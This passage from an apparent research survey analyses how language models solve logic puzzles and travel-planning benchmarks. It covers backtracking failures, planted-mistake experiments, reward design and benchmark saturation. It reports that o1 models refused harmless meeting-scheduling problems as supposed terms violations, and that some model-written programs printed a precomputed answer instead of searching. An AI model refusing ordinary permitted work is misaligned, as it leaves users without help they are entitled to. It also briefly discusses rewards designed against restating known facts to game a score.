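| Premature finalization | 3% | 9.5% | 10.12 | More wrong answers |

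When the model leaves or rejects a good branch, it writes much more text but does not clearly get more answers wrong. On zebra puzzles, it returned to 43% of the good branches it had abandoned but only 21% of those it had rejected. Never returning to the only correct case should lead to a wrong answer, but the model probably often reaches the same assignments by another route, which the tree records as a different branch.

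Infeasible derivations harm the answer more because the model seldom catches them. On zebra puzzles, it never checked 59% of them, and 89% of those it did check passed the first check. In one trace, the model tests whether Carol could live in house 4, which would put Bob in house 5. A clue rules out house 5 for Bob wherever Carol lives, so the model correctly rejects the case. It then tries Carol in house 6 and, four steps after citing the clue, puts Bob in house 5 again. It checks a different clue, which holds, and never notices the mistake.

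The odds ratio of 10 for premature finalization is less informative than it looks, because the definition includes committing to a wrong answer. When Li and colleagues counted only commitments that the model later revised, the ratio fell to 2.1.

The figures for abandonment are the least certain. Four experts reviewed a sample of the steps that ARBOR had flagged as underthinking and confirmed only 32% of them, compared with 78% for unsupported deductions such as infeasible derivations. They often could not tell from the text whether a branch was still viable. All the traces also come from one family of fairly small models. Abandonment was about as common at 32 billion parameters as at 1.7 billion, but this is weak evidence about the far larger models of late 2026.

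### Starting a model on the wrong path

A mistake that is common in failed traces may still be harmless. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting mistakes and measuring the effect. The benchmark has 900 grid puzzles of six kinds at three levels of difficulty. The best model tested, GPT-5 mini, solved 24% of the hard puzzles, but much stronger models have appeared since.

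Most of the analysis concerns DeepSeek V3.2, whose full traces were available. Another model labelled the mistakes in 455 failed traces. DeepSeek repeated its reasoning in 33% of them, committed early to a wrong configuration in 32%, lost track of the board in 18% and made an illegal move in 4%. It explicitly gave up in 76%, after about 42,000 tokens on average. That is five times the limit in ARBOR, so a higher token limit does not always lead to an answer.

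Maniparambil and colleagues used two of the puzzles for the experiment. In Bridges, the solver connects numbered islands so that each has as many bridges as its number, no bridges cross and all the islands form one network. In Undead, the solver places monsters in a grid with mirrors so that the number visible from each edge position matches a clue. The model had to continue from roughly the first 15% of a solution, which in some versions contained a planted mistake. The table gives percentage accuracy over 300 puzzles of each kind.

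| Planted mistake | Bridges | Undead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.7 |
| Wrong attempts, each followed by a retreat | 62.2 | 39.0 |
| Board that disagrees with the list of moves | 58.4 | 33.0 |
| Latest move breaks a rule | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Wrong path from the first move | 45.4 | 33.3 |

Broken rules were the rarest of these mistakes in the failed traces but among the most harmful when planted. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that they are so harmful because the board and the list of moves still agree, so the model can find the mistake only by checking the rules. Repeated attempts had no significant effect, which suggests that they are mostly a by-product of searching. That result is less clear for Undead, where one control condition, meant only to add similar text, lowered accuracy by nine points.

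The test that starts the model on a wrong path from the first move is the closest of these to backtracking, because the model has to detect the dead end and undo the moves it was given. It managed this on easy Bridges puzzles, with 94% accuracy after a wrong opening and 92% after a correct one. On medium puzzles, the wrong opening reduced accuracy from 82% to 43%, and on hard ones from 32% to 8%. In a separate test without any opening, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 88% of medium and 40% of hard puzzles, so it would have done much better to discard the wrong moves and start again.

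The model may have kept the moves because the prompt supplied them, and it might revise its own sooner. But it did recover from wrong openings on easy puzzles, so the source of the moves can't be the whole explanation. Larger boards allow more mistakes and require undoing more moves to correct them.

Asking the model to backtrack did not help either. When Maniparambil and colleagues added a sentence telling it to go back from dead ends, its accuracy on hard Bridges puzzles was 28%, compared with 40% for the ordinary prompt. None of the nine prompt changes they tried, including worked examples of recovering from a mistake, brought a significant improvement. With 50 puzzles per level, a small benefit could have gone undetected, but a large one is unlikely.

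### Reading the grid

A model can also fail a grid puzzle by misreading the grid before it makes any choices. A language model receives a drawn grid as a single sequence of tokens, and one token may cover parts of two cells. Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote the same puzzles as rows of numbers separated by commas, which aligned the cells more evenly with the tokens. Averaged over all levels, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on Bridges rose from 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 74% to 91%. Only the format had changed, so many of the earlier failures must have come from misreading the grid. On Undead, however, the new format lowered DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 44% to 18%.

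Maniparambil and colleagues then left the original puzzle as a drawing but gave DeepSeek V3.2 tools that kept track of the board. On hard Bridges puzzles, accuracy was 40% without tools. It rose to 50% with tools that listed the bridges still needed, the legal moves and the connected groups of islands, but fell to 26% with tools that only made moves and redrew the board. They conclude that the main obstacle in Bridges is extracting the constraints from the grid, not reasoning with them.

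The change of format is good evidence that extraction matters, but the tools experiment supports the rest of that conclusion less strongly. The success rate rose from 40% to 50%, a gain of only five puzzles out of 50. Even with an accurate list of the remaining constraints at every step, the model failed on half of the puzzles, so something else must have gone wrong. The planted wrong openings suggest that poor recovery from early mistakes is part of it.

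Sudoku also requires a model to keep track of the board. *BeyondBench* reports accuracy of 80–90% on 4×4 grids and below 10% on 9×9 grids. Accuracy can drop when a model loses track of its cells while trying to backtrack, as the model mentioned earlier did, but one trace is not enough to tell how much of the drop this explains.

### Paying for new deductions

If mistakes in the middle of a trace cause many of the failures, it may help to reward good steps as well as correct answers. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on ZebraLogic in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*. Their method, SPRING, requires the model to write each deduction both in ordinary language and as a formal statement that Z3 can check.

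A statement is valid if it follows from the clues. A valid statement is also novel if it does not repeat a clue or follow from earlier deductions and the basic rules of the grid. In the example with three houses, "Cal lives in house 3" is a novel deduction. "Cal does not live in house 2" would be novel before that deduction but not after it, because nobody lives in two houses. Without the novelty condition, a model could collect rewards by restating information it already had.

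The full reward is

$$R = 0.15p + 0.10f + 0.60a + (0.5 + 0.5a)(0.40n + 0.30c - 0.15k)$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while $p$ and $f$ reward output that the program can read. The other terms measure novel deductions ($n$), agreement between the deductions and the final answer ($c$) and contradictions ($k$). If each of these ranges from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with perfect steps scores 0.60. A correct answer in the right format scores 0.85 even if its steps score nothing, so the reward still favors correct answers.

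Ali and colleagues trained four models with GRPO on 250 puzzles and tested them on 700 others. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. For the untrained models and those trained with an outcome reward, it gives the result from the better of two prompts.

| Model | Untrained | Outcome reward | SPRING without the novelty term | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9 | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
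| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0 | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 18.7 | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

SPRING did better than the outcome reward for every model, by 15 points for the smallest and six or seven for the others. Without the novelty term, three of the four models did worse than with the outcome reward alone. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also wrote longer traces without it, with 35 steps per solved puzzle instead of 22.

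The gains over the untrained models overstate how much reasoning the training added. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 50.4% of the puzzles here but 70.2% in Li and colleagues' test, which used a heavily overlapping set of puzzles, nearly the same token limit and a different prompt. Much of the improvement from the outcome reward may therefore come from learning to answer in the required form. The comparison between SPRING and the outcome reward is fairer, because both versions could learn that form during training.

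SPRING teaches deduction more directly than search. Each puzzle has only one solution, so if the model formally states that Cal lives in house 2 when he doesn't, the statement contradicts the clues and earns a penalty, even if the model was only testing it. The model can avoid the penalty by testing the case in ordinary language and formally stating only the result, "Cal does not live in house 2". It is then rewarded for what it learned from the dead end, but not for backtracking out of it. Yuan and colleagues' rewards for each Sudoku move similarly favored forced steps.

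Z3 tests each deduction against the model's own translation of the clues, so a model that mistranslates a clue can earn a reward for steps that follow from the mistranslation.

### How much is deduction and how much is search

In Qwen3-8B's correct zebra traces, about 62% of the tokens were in steps on the path to the final answer. The rest included rejected cases, repeated work and deductions that the answer did not need. Since the model changed direction only once every 40 steps, it mostly propagated constraints and occasionally tested a case. This is a reasonable way to solve these puzzles, and conventional solvers also alternate between propagating and guessing.

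Bridges relies even more on deduction. The puzzle generator sets difficulty by how deep a chain of deductions is needed to solve a puzzle without backtracking. A model that commits to a move too early has therefore guessed when it could have deduced the next move. Better propagation would prevent some of these mistakes, which may be why rewarding new deductions helps.

That approach usually fails on the largest puzzles. After training with SPRING, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 92% of the small zebra puzzles, 89% of the medium ones and 78% of the large ones, but only 20% of the extra-large ones, which have at least ten billion possible grids. It solved 3% of the puzzles with six houses and six attributes. The average number of new deductions rose from 2.8 on small puzzles to 4.9 on large ones, then fell to 2.1 on extra-large ones, which should require the most. Some traces may have reached the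 output limit of about 8,000 tokens, so these figures do not prove that the model had run out of forced steps. But a solver that does run out has to test cases, and when Qwen3-8B tested cases, it spent too long on dead branches, reopened cases it had rejected, and failed to apply in one case what it had found in another.

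## Calendars, meetings and trips: from o1 to saturated tests

People are more likely to ask a model for a meeting time or a travel plan than for the solution to a zebra puzzle. Natural Plan, a set of such requests that Google DeepMind published in June 2024, became a widely used test of planning. OpenAI's first reasoning models did very well on its calendar problems and very badly on its largest trip problems, as we would expect if they chose greedily. By 2026, one of Google's models got nearly all the trip problems it was given right on the first attempt, but its score does not show how it solved them.

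### One time slot or a chain of cities

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) presents 1,000 calendar problems, 1,000 meeting problems and 1,600 trip-planning problems. The prompt includes all the information a model needs, such as flight connections and driving times.

In a calendar problem, the model has to find half an hour or an hour when everyone is free. In one example, Gerald and Melissa want the earliest free half hour between 9:00 and 17:00. Crossing out their busy periods leaves 9:30–10:00, 11:00–12:00 and 16:00–17:00, so they meet at 9:30. The starting time is the only variable, so the constraints don't link it to any other choice, and there is no earlier choice to backtrack to.

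In a meeting problem, the model plans a day in San Francisco for a user who wants to see as many friends as possible. Each friend is at one place for a limited time, so each meeting affects the next. In one problem, Melissa is in North Beach until 1:30 p.m. Anthony is in Chinatown, six minutes away, from 1:15 to 2:30, and the meeting with him must last an hour. If the user stays with Melissa until she leaves, only 54 minutes remain for Anthony.

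Trip planning has the most tightly coupled constraints. The model must order three to ten European cities using only direct flights, spend a set number of days in each, and attend some events on fixed dates. Zheng and colleagues added constraints until only one itinerary was correct.

One of the smallest trips lasts 14 days, with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. The user wants to meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14. Direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities, but not those two with each other. The stays add up to 16 days, two more than the trip lasts. They fit because a travel day counts as a day in both cities. A trip with $N$ cities has $N - 1$ flights, so the stays $d_i$ and the total length $T$ must satisfy

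$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i - (N - 1) = T$$

which here is 16 − 2 = 14. London has to come in the middle because of the flights. Starting in Bucharest would put that stay on days 1 to 5, too early for the friend, so the trip has to start in Reykjavik:

| City | Days | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik | 1–7 | 7 |
| London | 7–10 | 4 |
| Bucharest | 10–14 | 5 |

Constraint propagation solves this trip without a guess. Larger trips offer more chances to go wrong. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) includes one with six cities and 18 days. Events fix Tallinn on days 1–4, Bucharest on days 6–10 and Dublin on days 10–14. Prague (2 days), Budapest (2) and Split (5) have no fixed dates. A solver might leave Prague until after Dublin, since there is a direct flight. That choice breaks no rule, but it leads to a dead end because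 only Budapest could then fill the gap between Tallinn and Bucharest, and there is no flight from Tallinn to Budapest.

A solver that places the dated cities first avoids this. Split fits only at the end, on days 14–18, so Prague and Budapest must share the gap. Prague must come first because it has a flight from Tallinn. So even some of the larger trips need little or no backtracking if the solver starts with the dates.

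Zheng and colleagues tested five models in 2024. The best scores were 48.9% of the problems on calendars, 47.0% on meetings and 34.8% on trips. On trips with ten cities, every model scored below 5%. When asked to check their itineraries and correct any mistakes, the models were less accurate.

### How o1 did in 2024

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested two early versions of o1, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Besides Natural Plan, they used graph colouring and TravelPlanner, an earlier test in which the model plans several days of transport, hotels, meals and sights within a budget. For the hardest problems, they also ran o1-preview in a loop with a program that checked each answer and sent wrong ones back with feedback. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

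| Test | Problems | o1-mini | o1-preview | o1-preview with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendars | 1,000 | 94 | not tested | not tested |
| Trips with ten cities | 200 | 1 | 4 | 15.5 |
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 1.7 | 10 | 65 |
| Graph colouring, original set | 220 | 96 | not tested | not tested |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 50 | 50 | 64 | 94 |

Both models refused the meeting problems and flagged them as possible violations of OpenAI's terms.

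The 94% and 4% scores are not directly comparable, because the first covers calendars of every size and the second covers only the largest trips. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) report that o1-preview solved 36.2% of 320 trips with three to ten cities and 44.2% of 500 meeting problems. It still did much worse on both tasks than on calendars, but it could solve a substantial share of the trips.

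### Does greedy choice explain the gap?

A greedy solver can schedule a meeting by going through the day and taking the first slot that suits everyone, because no later choice can make that slot invalid. On a ten-city trip, a flight that looks fine when the solver picks it may make a later city unreachable. A greedy solver should therefore do well on calendars and get worse as trips include more cities, as o1 did.

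In an example from Lee and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, appears to plan a trip greedily. The user wants five days in Madrid and has to be there on days 3–7. The model starts the trip in Madrid on day 1 and stays until day 7, which covers the required days but makes the stay two days too long. The whole trip lasts 19 days instead of 16. Another attempt makes the same mistake, then cuts the last city, Riga, to one day, which brings the total to 16. In the accepted solution, the user visits Frankfurt before Madrid. That solution uses a flight missing from the printed list, so the example shows the kind of mistake better than it shows how hard the problem is.

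The graph-colouring results fit the greedy explanation less well. The prompt allowed only the smallest number of colours that works, so the choices are clearly coupled. Colouring greedily in a good order may have been enough to solve the original graphs, but o1-preview also solved 64% of the harder ones, each with about 60 connections. If coupling alone explained its failures on trip planning, it should have done much worse on these graphs.

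Small mistakes could also cause the collapse. A ten-city trip has ten lengths of stay and nine flights, besides its dated events. A model that got each of these 19 details right 85% of the time, independently, would produce a correct plan less than 5% of the time, even if it never ran into a dead end. Format errors may also have lowered the scores, because Natural Plan's original scoring accepts only an exact match with the reference itinerary. The effect of a limit on reasoning is harder to assess because users could neither see o1-preview's reasoning nor control its length, though the model wrote about 8,000 tokens per trip on average.

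The simplest alternative explanation is that a model misinterprets the travel days. If each day counts for only one city, the 14-day trip needs 16 days, so even a perfect backtracking search would find no solution. Zhang and colleagues print two traces from gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the six-city trip. In one, the model adds up the stays, gets 23 days for an 18-day trip, and infers that some stays must overlap. That trace led to a plan that met every constraint. In the other, the model treats the overlap between Bucharest and Dublin on day 10 as a conflict, and its plan met none of the constraints.

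The checker's effect on o1-preview is also hard to interpret. TravelPlanner enforces rules that the prompt leaves out, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice, and Lee and colleagues suggest that models learn them only from feedback. So some of the rise from 10% to 65% may come from learning the rules rather than from better search. Trips improved least, but Valmeekam and colleagues stopped after four rounds because of the cost, whereas TravelPlanner had ten.

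### Meeting every constraint at once

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,000 harder calendar problems that also involved time zones, breaks between meetings and priorities. Most of the models met at least 70% of the constraints. But the early reasoning models o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet met every constraint in at least 80% of the problems, while models without long reasoning, such as GPT-4o, did so in fewer than half.

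Scoring itineraries by the share of constraints they meet can hide this difference. When Zhang and colleagues did this, GPT-4o scored 55.7%. In the original Natural Plan tests, it had produced a fully correct itinerary for only 3.7% of trips. The set-ups differed, but a partly correct itinerary is clearly much easier to produce than a fully correct one.

Balachandran and colleagues credit the reasoning models with checking their answers and trying again. That is plausible, but it does not require backtracking, because the model is still choosing a single slot. It can test each slot against every constraint until one passes. If it tries 80 possible slots in random order, it needs about two checks on average when 40 of them work, and about 16 when only four work. Balachandran and colleagues found that as the share of workable slots shrank, the reasoning models wrote more, as this procedure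 would require, and accuracy fell.

One reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was an exception. It did no better overall than some of the models without long reasoning, and it made mistakes even on simple requirements such as the length of the meeting. Poor search probably wasn't the cause, because o3-mini scored highest of the nine models on the study's 3-SAT problems.

### Which models have saturated Natural Plan

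La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* and describe Natural Plan as already saturated by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They also built a system in which the language model translates the request into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a conventional planner searches for a plan. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, this is an average over three runs of 50 problems per task.

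| Model | Who searches | Calendars | Meetings | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Model | 88.0 | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| | Planner | 93.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Model | 82.9 | 85.3 | 5.3 |
| | Planner | 85.3 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Model | 93.0 | 84.4 | 98.4 |
| | Planner | 93.0 | 84.0 | 98.0 |

The tests are saturated for Gemini 3 Flash but not for GPT-5.4, which solved only one trip in twenty. Without Gemini's result, GPT-5.4's scores would look like a more extreme version of the split o1 showed in 2024.

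But GPT-5.4's failure on trips probably has little to do with search. Its score did not improve when a conventional planner did the searching. La Malfa and colleagues inspected the answers and found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 counted a travel day only for the city of departure, whereas the reference answers count it for both cities. They did not rescore the trips under the models' convention, so they have not shown that this explains every failure. The miscount would explain why the planner did not help, because a planner given the wrong day count cannot find the right itinerary. On meetings, however, the planner more than doubled GPT-5-mini's score, so search may have been an obstacle for that model there.

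Scoring errors also affect the results, though not enough to explain the gap on trips. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each plan matched the reference answer. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, the score varied by up to 12 percentage points on meetings but only two on trips. Some calendar problems also have several valid slots, but the benchmark accepts only one, so a score of 93% may be close to the maximum.

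A hint in the prompt can help a lot when a model misreads the task. Zhang and colleagues gave each model examples of its own better reasoning on trips. The share of constraints that gpt-oss-120B met rose from 36.7% to 80.3%, with no more than 800 tokens of reasoning per trip. The smaller gpt-oss-20B gained only seven points. The examples did not improve either model's general search ability, so the large gain suggests that gpt-oss-120B had been approaching the task wrongly.

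### Writing a program instead of a plan

A model can also write a program that finds the plan. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, compared direct answers with programs written in ordinary Python or for the solver Z3. They gave six models, including R1 and GPT-5, 100 problems from each of Natural Plan's three tasks and 100 zebra puzzles. They checked each Natural Plan answer against every constraint, so a valid plan counted even if it differed from the reference answer. Their prompt showed a sample itinerary in which one city's stay ended on day 2 and the next began on day 2, which reveals the rule about travel days.

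In about two-thirds of the model-task combinations, models did worse when they wrote a program than when they answered directly. Programs were consistently worse on trips, although R1 and Qwen3-32B did better with them on meetings. If search had been the main obstacle on trips, having a program do the search should have helped most there.

The programs usually ran, but many solved a slightly different problem from the one given. In most of the logical mistakes that Amonkar and colleagues examined, the model had written a constraint incorrectly, such as starting a meeting at 9:16 instead of 9:18. Translating problems into programs worked much better for the menu puzzles of Hazra and colleagues, which repeat one simple kind of constraint, whereas a trip combines several kinds that are easy to misstate. Programs also became less reliable as problems gained constraints. In 10 of 12 comparisons,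 they were less than half as accurate on the most constrained fifth of the problems as on the least constrained fifth.

Some of the programs did not search. In one, o3-mini worked out in the comments that Bucharest takes days 1–7, Lyon days 7–13 and Porto days 13–16, and the code then prints this answer. Amonkar and colleagues read 160 traces from R1 and Qwen3 and found that the models often enumerated possibilities and backtracked when they were supposed to be writing constraints. The reasoning was mainly about code in fewer than half of R1's traces. This is direct evidence that R1 backtracks on everyday scheduling problems, even when the task does not call for it. But Amonkar and colleagues did not count how often the backtracking found the right plan.

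### Evolving whole plans

A model that rarely solves a trip in one attempt can still solve most trips if another program manages the search. Lee and colleagues did this with Mind Evolution, a method that works on complete plans:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash writes several plans independently.
2. A program scores each plan on all the constraints and describes the violations in words.
3. The model, first as a critic and then as an author, discusses the mistakes and writes a revised plan, often combining several earlier ones.
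4. Plans with higher scores are more likely to serve as a basis for new ones, but weaker plans keep some chance.
5. The process repeats in four separate groups that occasionally exchange their best plans, until a plan passes or the method has produced about 800.

Lee and colleagues left out the calendar task because trying every slot would solve it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in the other two tasks and in TravelPlanner.

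| Method | Trips | Meetings | TravelPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one attempt | 20.6 | 20.8 | 5.6 |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 36.2 | 44.2 | 11.7 |
| Flash, up to 800 independent attempts | 77.2 | 69.4 | 55.6 |
| Flash, ten plans with repeated revision | 74.4 | 62.0 | 82.8 |
| Flash with Mind Evolution | 96.2 | 85.0 | 95.6 |

The method solved all 320 trips when the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro was used on the remaining problems. Without Gemini 1.5 Pro, it cost about 17 cents per trip, compared with 53 cents for a single attempt by o1-preview.

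Independent attempts work surprisingly well on trips, as they did on Countdown. Flash's success rate per attempt averages 20.6%, but it varies widely between trips. If it were 20.6% for every trip, 800 attempts would almost always be enough, yet 23% of the trips remained unsolved. The success rate on those must have been close to zero. Mind Evolution solved most of them because it could revise plans that were nearly right.

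Mind Evolution is joint search by repair, like the min-conflicts rule of Minton and colleagues. The language model proposes the changes, but the checking program tests each plan against every rule without error. A reasoning model working alone has to do that checking itself. On TravelPlanner, adding the written feedback to a version that received only scores raised success from 76.1% to 91.1%.

### One score, several procedures

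Gemini 3 Flash in effect handles each trip's constraints together. Each trip has only one correct itinerary, so the order, dates, stays and flights all have to agree. Ten-city trips make up an eighth of the benchmark, or about six in a random sample of 50. The model scored 98.4%, a failure rate of less than one in 50, so it must have solved most of the ten-city trips, on which o1-preview had scored 4%. A procedure that only picked the nearest convenient flight and patched the result would be very unlikely to solve that many.

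However, several better procedures could also produce this score. Gemini 1.5 Flash with Mind Evolution scored almost as high by repairing whole plans, guided by a checker's results. A model could also backtrack through the cities, or place the dated events first and deduce the rest, as in the six-city example. The problems have been public since 2024, so newer models may also have been trained on them or on similar ones.

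To tell these procedures apart, researchers would need trips with few dated events, where deduction can settle only part of the plan, and full traces showing which city the model moves when a plan fails. La Malfa and colleagues report neither. In *WorldTravel*, Wang, Yang and Que (2026) criticise older travel tests because their constraints are so loosely linked that local choices are often enough. Newer tests are also far from saturated. In *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for only 46.2% of 533 solvable trips. Most of its plans were physically possible, but only about half met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs.

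## Itineraries with tightly linked bookings

Gemini 3 Flash's near-perfect score on Natural Plan did not show how it finds its itineraries, partly because many of those trips need little search. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues released WorldTravel, a benchmark of sightseeing days in which one booking can decide whether later ones are possible. Models do badly on it, and the researchers conclude that models struggle to coordinate linked bookings. That may be true, but accuracy would fall steeply as constraints are added even if the bookings did not affect each other.

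### A day that depends on its first booking

WorldTravel has 150 tasks, 30 each in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. The model looks up opening hours, free slots and prices, then writes a timetable. If $s_i$ and $f_i$ are the start and finish of activity $i$, a feasible plan has to meet four kinds of hard constraint:

| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entry slot | $s_i \in R_i$ | The activity starts at a time that is free to book |
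| Opening window | $[s_i, f_i] \subseteq W_i$ | The whole visit falls within opening hours |
| Dwell time | $f_i - s_i \ge p_i$ | The visit lasts at least the minimum time $p_i$ |
| Travel and buffer | $s_j \ge f_i + \tau_{ij} + \delta_j$ | The next activity $j$ starts only after the journey $\tau_{ij}$ and an arrival buffer $\delta_j$ for queues or security |

Prices and the choice of hotel count as soft constraints, which do not affect feasibility.

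Suppose a museum admits visitors at 9:00 or 10:30 and a visit takes two hours. A restaurant 15 minutes away serves an hour-long lunch at 11:30 or 13:00. A guided tour, 20 minutes from the restaurant, starts only at 14:00, and visitors must arrive 15 minutes early.

Entering the museum at 10:30 breaks no rule. The traveller leaves at 12:30, has lunch at 13:00 and finishes at 14:00. By the last formula, the traveller could start the tour no earlier than 14:00 + 20 minutes + 15 minutes = 14:35, and so misses it. The traveller can't take the earlier lunch because it falls during the museum visit. The planner has to go back to the first booking and choose the 9:00 entry. Lunch then runs from 11:30 to 12:30, and the traveller could start the tour as early as 13:05.

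The real tasks leave similarly little spare time. In one Berlin task, a family has to enter a museum in a former bunker at 14:00, stay at least four hours, and reach the cathedral 15 minutes before an 18:30 visit. That leaves at most 15 minutes for the journey.

### The charge against older travel tests

Wang and colleagues criticise TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel, a similar test set in China, for splitting a trip into separate problems that a greedy planner can solve. They count about three constraints per task in TravelPlanner, eight in ChinaTravel and more than 15 in WorldTravel, including the soft ones.

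However, a count of constraints does not measure coupling. Greedy choice failed on the three meetings even though they had only three constraints, while a plan with 15 constraints needs no search if each one concerns a different booking. A direct test would be to count how many tasks in the older benchmarks a simple greedy program can solve. The criticism may be right for many of those tasks, but that would not make them easy for a language model. For example, o1-preview solved only a tenth of TravelPlanner's problems.

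### Mistakes that greedy choice would avoid

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested, producing feasible plans for 32.67% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.33%, and the weakest model, a version of Qwen3, scored 2.67%. Five people with graduate-level education scored 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks. These scores are from tests where the tools returned text. When GPT-5.2 had to read the same information from screenshots of web pages, its score fell to 19.33%.

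Wang and colleagues tested planning separately from information lookup by choosing the 30 tasks with the most fixed entry times and putting every slot, opening window, travel time and buffer in the prompt. GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans for 36.67% of these tasks, the same share as when it had to find the information itself. Four other models also did not improve on average. This is good evidence that missing information was not the main obstacle. Some failures could still come from misreading the request, because the model had to decide, for instance, whether the traveller wanted a quick or thorough visit, which changes the minimum dwell time.

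The two failures that Wang and colleagues illustrate look more like misreading than greedy planning. In one, an exhibition tour runs at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00, but the model schedules it in the morning. In the other, the traveller asks for an in-depth visit, which takes four to five hours, but the model allows only two. Each plan breaks a rule about a single venue. A greedy planner that checked each booking on its own would avoid both mistakes. It would fail later, when bookings that were each valid left no room for the next one.

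The scoring may also mark some valid plans as wrong. For many activities, the program checks whether the plan uses the entry time in the reference solution. This is fair if only one plan works, and Wang and colleagues blocked time slots to remove the alternatives. They say this often left a single valid itinerary, so a few tasks may still have more than one.

### How fast accuracy should fall without coupling

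Wang and colleagues found that feasibility dropped sharply as tasks gained hard constraints, and describe a limit at about ten. Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. GPT-5.2 met about 78% of the hard constraints on average. If it met each one with probability 0.78, independently of the others, it would meet all of six constraints 23% of the time, but all of ten only

$$0.78^{10} \approx 0.08$$

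or 8% of the time. No booking has to affect another for this to happen.

On average, the ten models produced feasible plans for 36.3% of the tasks with six or seven hard constraints. By the same calculation, this corresponds to meeting each constraint about 86% of the time. The table shows what would happen if that rate stayed the same in larger tasks.

| Hard constraints | Feasible plans, average of ten models (%) | Expected at a constant, independent rate (%) |
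|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3 | 36 |
| 8–9 | 18.3 | 27 |
| 10–11 | 3.4 | 19 |
| 12–13 | 3.1 | 14 |

If the constraints were independent, accuracy would roughly halve between the first group and the third. It fell by a factor of more than ten, so the number of constraints does not fully explain the drop. Coupling could account for the rest, but so could a larger share of difficult constraints. Entry slots were the hardest kind, and on average the models got all of them right in only 27% of the tasks. Feasibility had already halved at eight or nine, so there is no sign of a special limit at ten.

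GPT-5.2's mistakes tended to occur in the same plans. It got all the entry times right in 51 tasks, all the dwell times right in 75 and all the early arrivals right in 113. If these successes were unrelated, about 19 plans would have been right in all three respects, but 49 were feasible. A plan with correct entry times was therefore nearly always correct in everything else. Linked bookings would produce this pattern, because one wrong entry time can cut a visit short and make the next journey impossible. Differences in difficulty between tasks would also produce it.

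The 30 tasks with the most fixed entry times give a rough test of coupling's effect. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 36.67% of them, compared with 32.67% of the whole benchmark, and the five models tested averaged about 18%, compared with 17% overall. Coupling, as Wang and colleagues measure it, therefore had no visible effect. The comparison is weak because 30 tasks are few and many of them probably had fewer than ten hard constraints. GPT-5.2 succeeded on only 13.5% of the tasks with ten or eleven hard constraints.

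Fixed entry times are also a doubtful measure of how much search a task needs. If a venue has only one free slot, a planner can use constraint propagation to fix that booking first and plan the rest around it, as with the dated events in Natural Plan. The planner has to search when several slots look usable but only one leads to a complete plan. Counting how often a standard solver backtracks, as ZebraLogic does, would measure the need for search better.

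### The missing control

To test whether coupling causes the failures, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the number of constraints fixed. In the museum day example, if the guided tour also ran at 15:00, the 10:30 museum entry would no longer be a dead end, because the traveller could finish lunch at 14:00 and take the later tour. The two versions have the same venues and number of constraints, and their prompts differ only in the added tour time. A planner that searched jointly would solve both versions, but a greedy planner that starts with the 10:30 entry would solve only the easier one.

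Wang and colleagues already block slots to create their tasks, so they could make such pairs by leaving some slots open. The gap between a model's scores on the two versions would measure how much coupling lowers its performance. Running the same model with reasoning switched on and off would show whether reasoning narrows that gap. Higher scores on both versions would not be enough to show that reasoning helps with coupling, since it could also help a model read opening hours or add up travel times.

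### Impossible trips that one check can expose

*TREK* tests a wider range of requirements than WorldTravel. An agent has to arrange direct flights, hotels, sights and sometimes rental cars within a budget, using a synthetic database of 375 cities. GPT-5.6 did best by far, scoring 46.2% on the solvable tasks. The median score among the 15 models was 6.6%, and the lowest was zero.

GPT-5.6's most common failure, which had little to do with timing, was missing some of the traveller's unstated needs. This happened in 53.7% of the tasks that had such needs. If the request mentions pets, for example, the plan needs a hotel with facilities for pets, and the agent can check this one hotel at a time. The budget links the hotel to the other bookings, because a suitable hotel may cost more and leave less for everything else. In about half of the solvable tasks, the budget is only 2–10% above the cost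 of the cheapest valid plan. But GPT-5.6 went over budget in only about 5% of tasks, so many of its failures may come from not recognising what the traveller needs.

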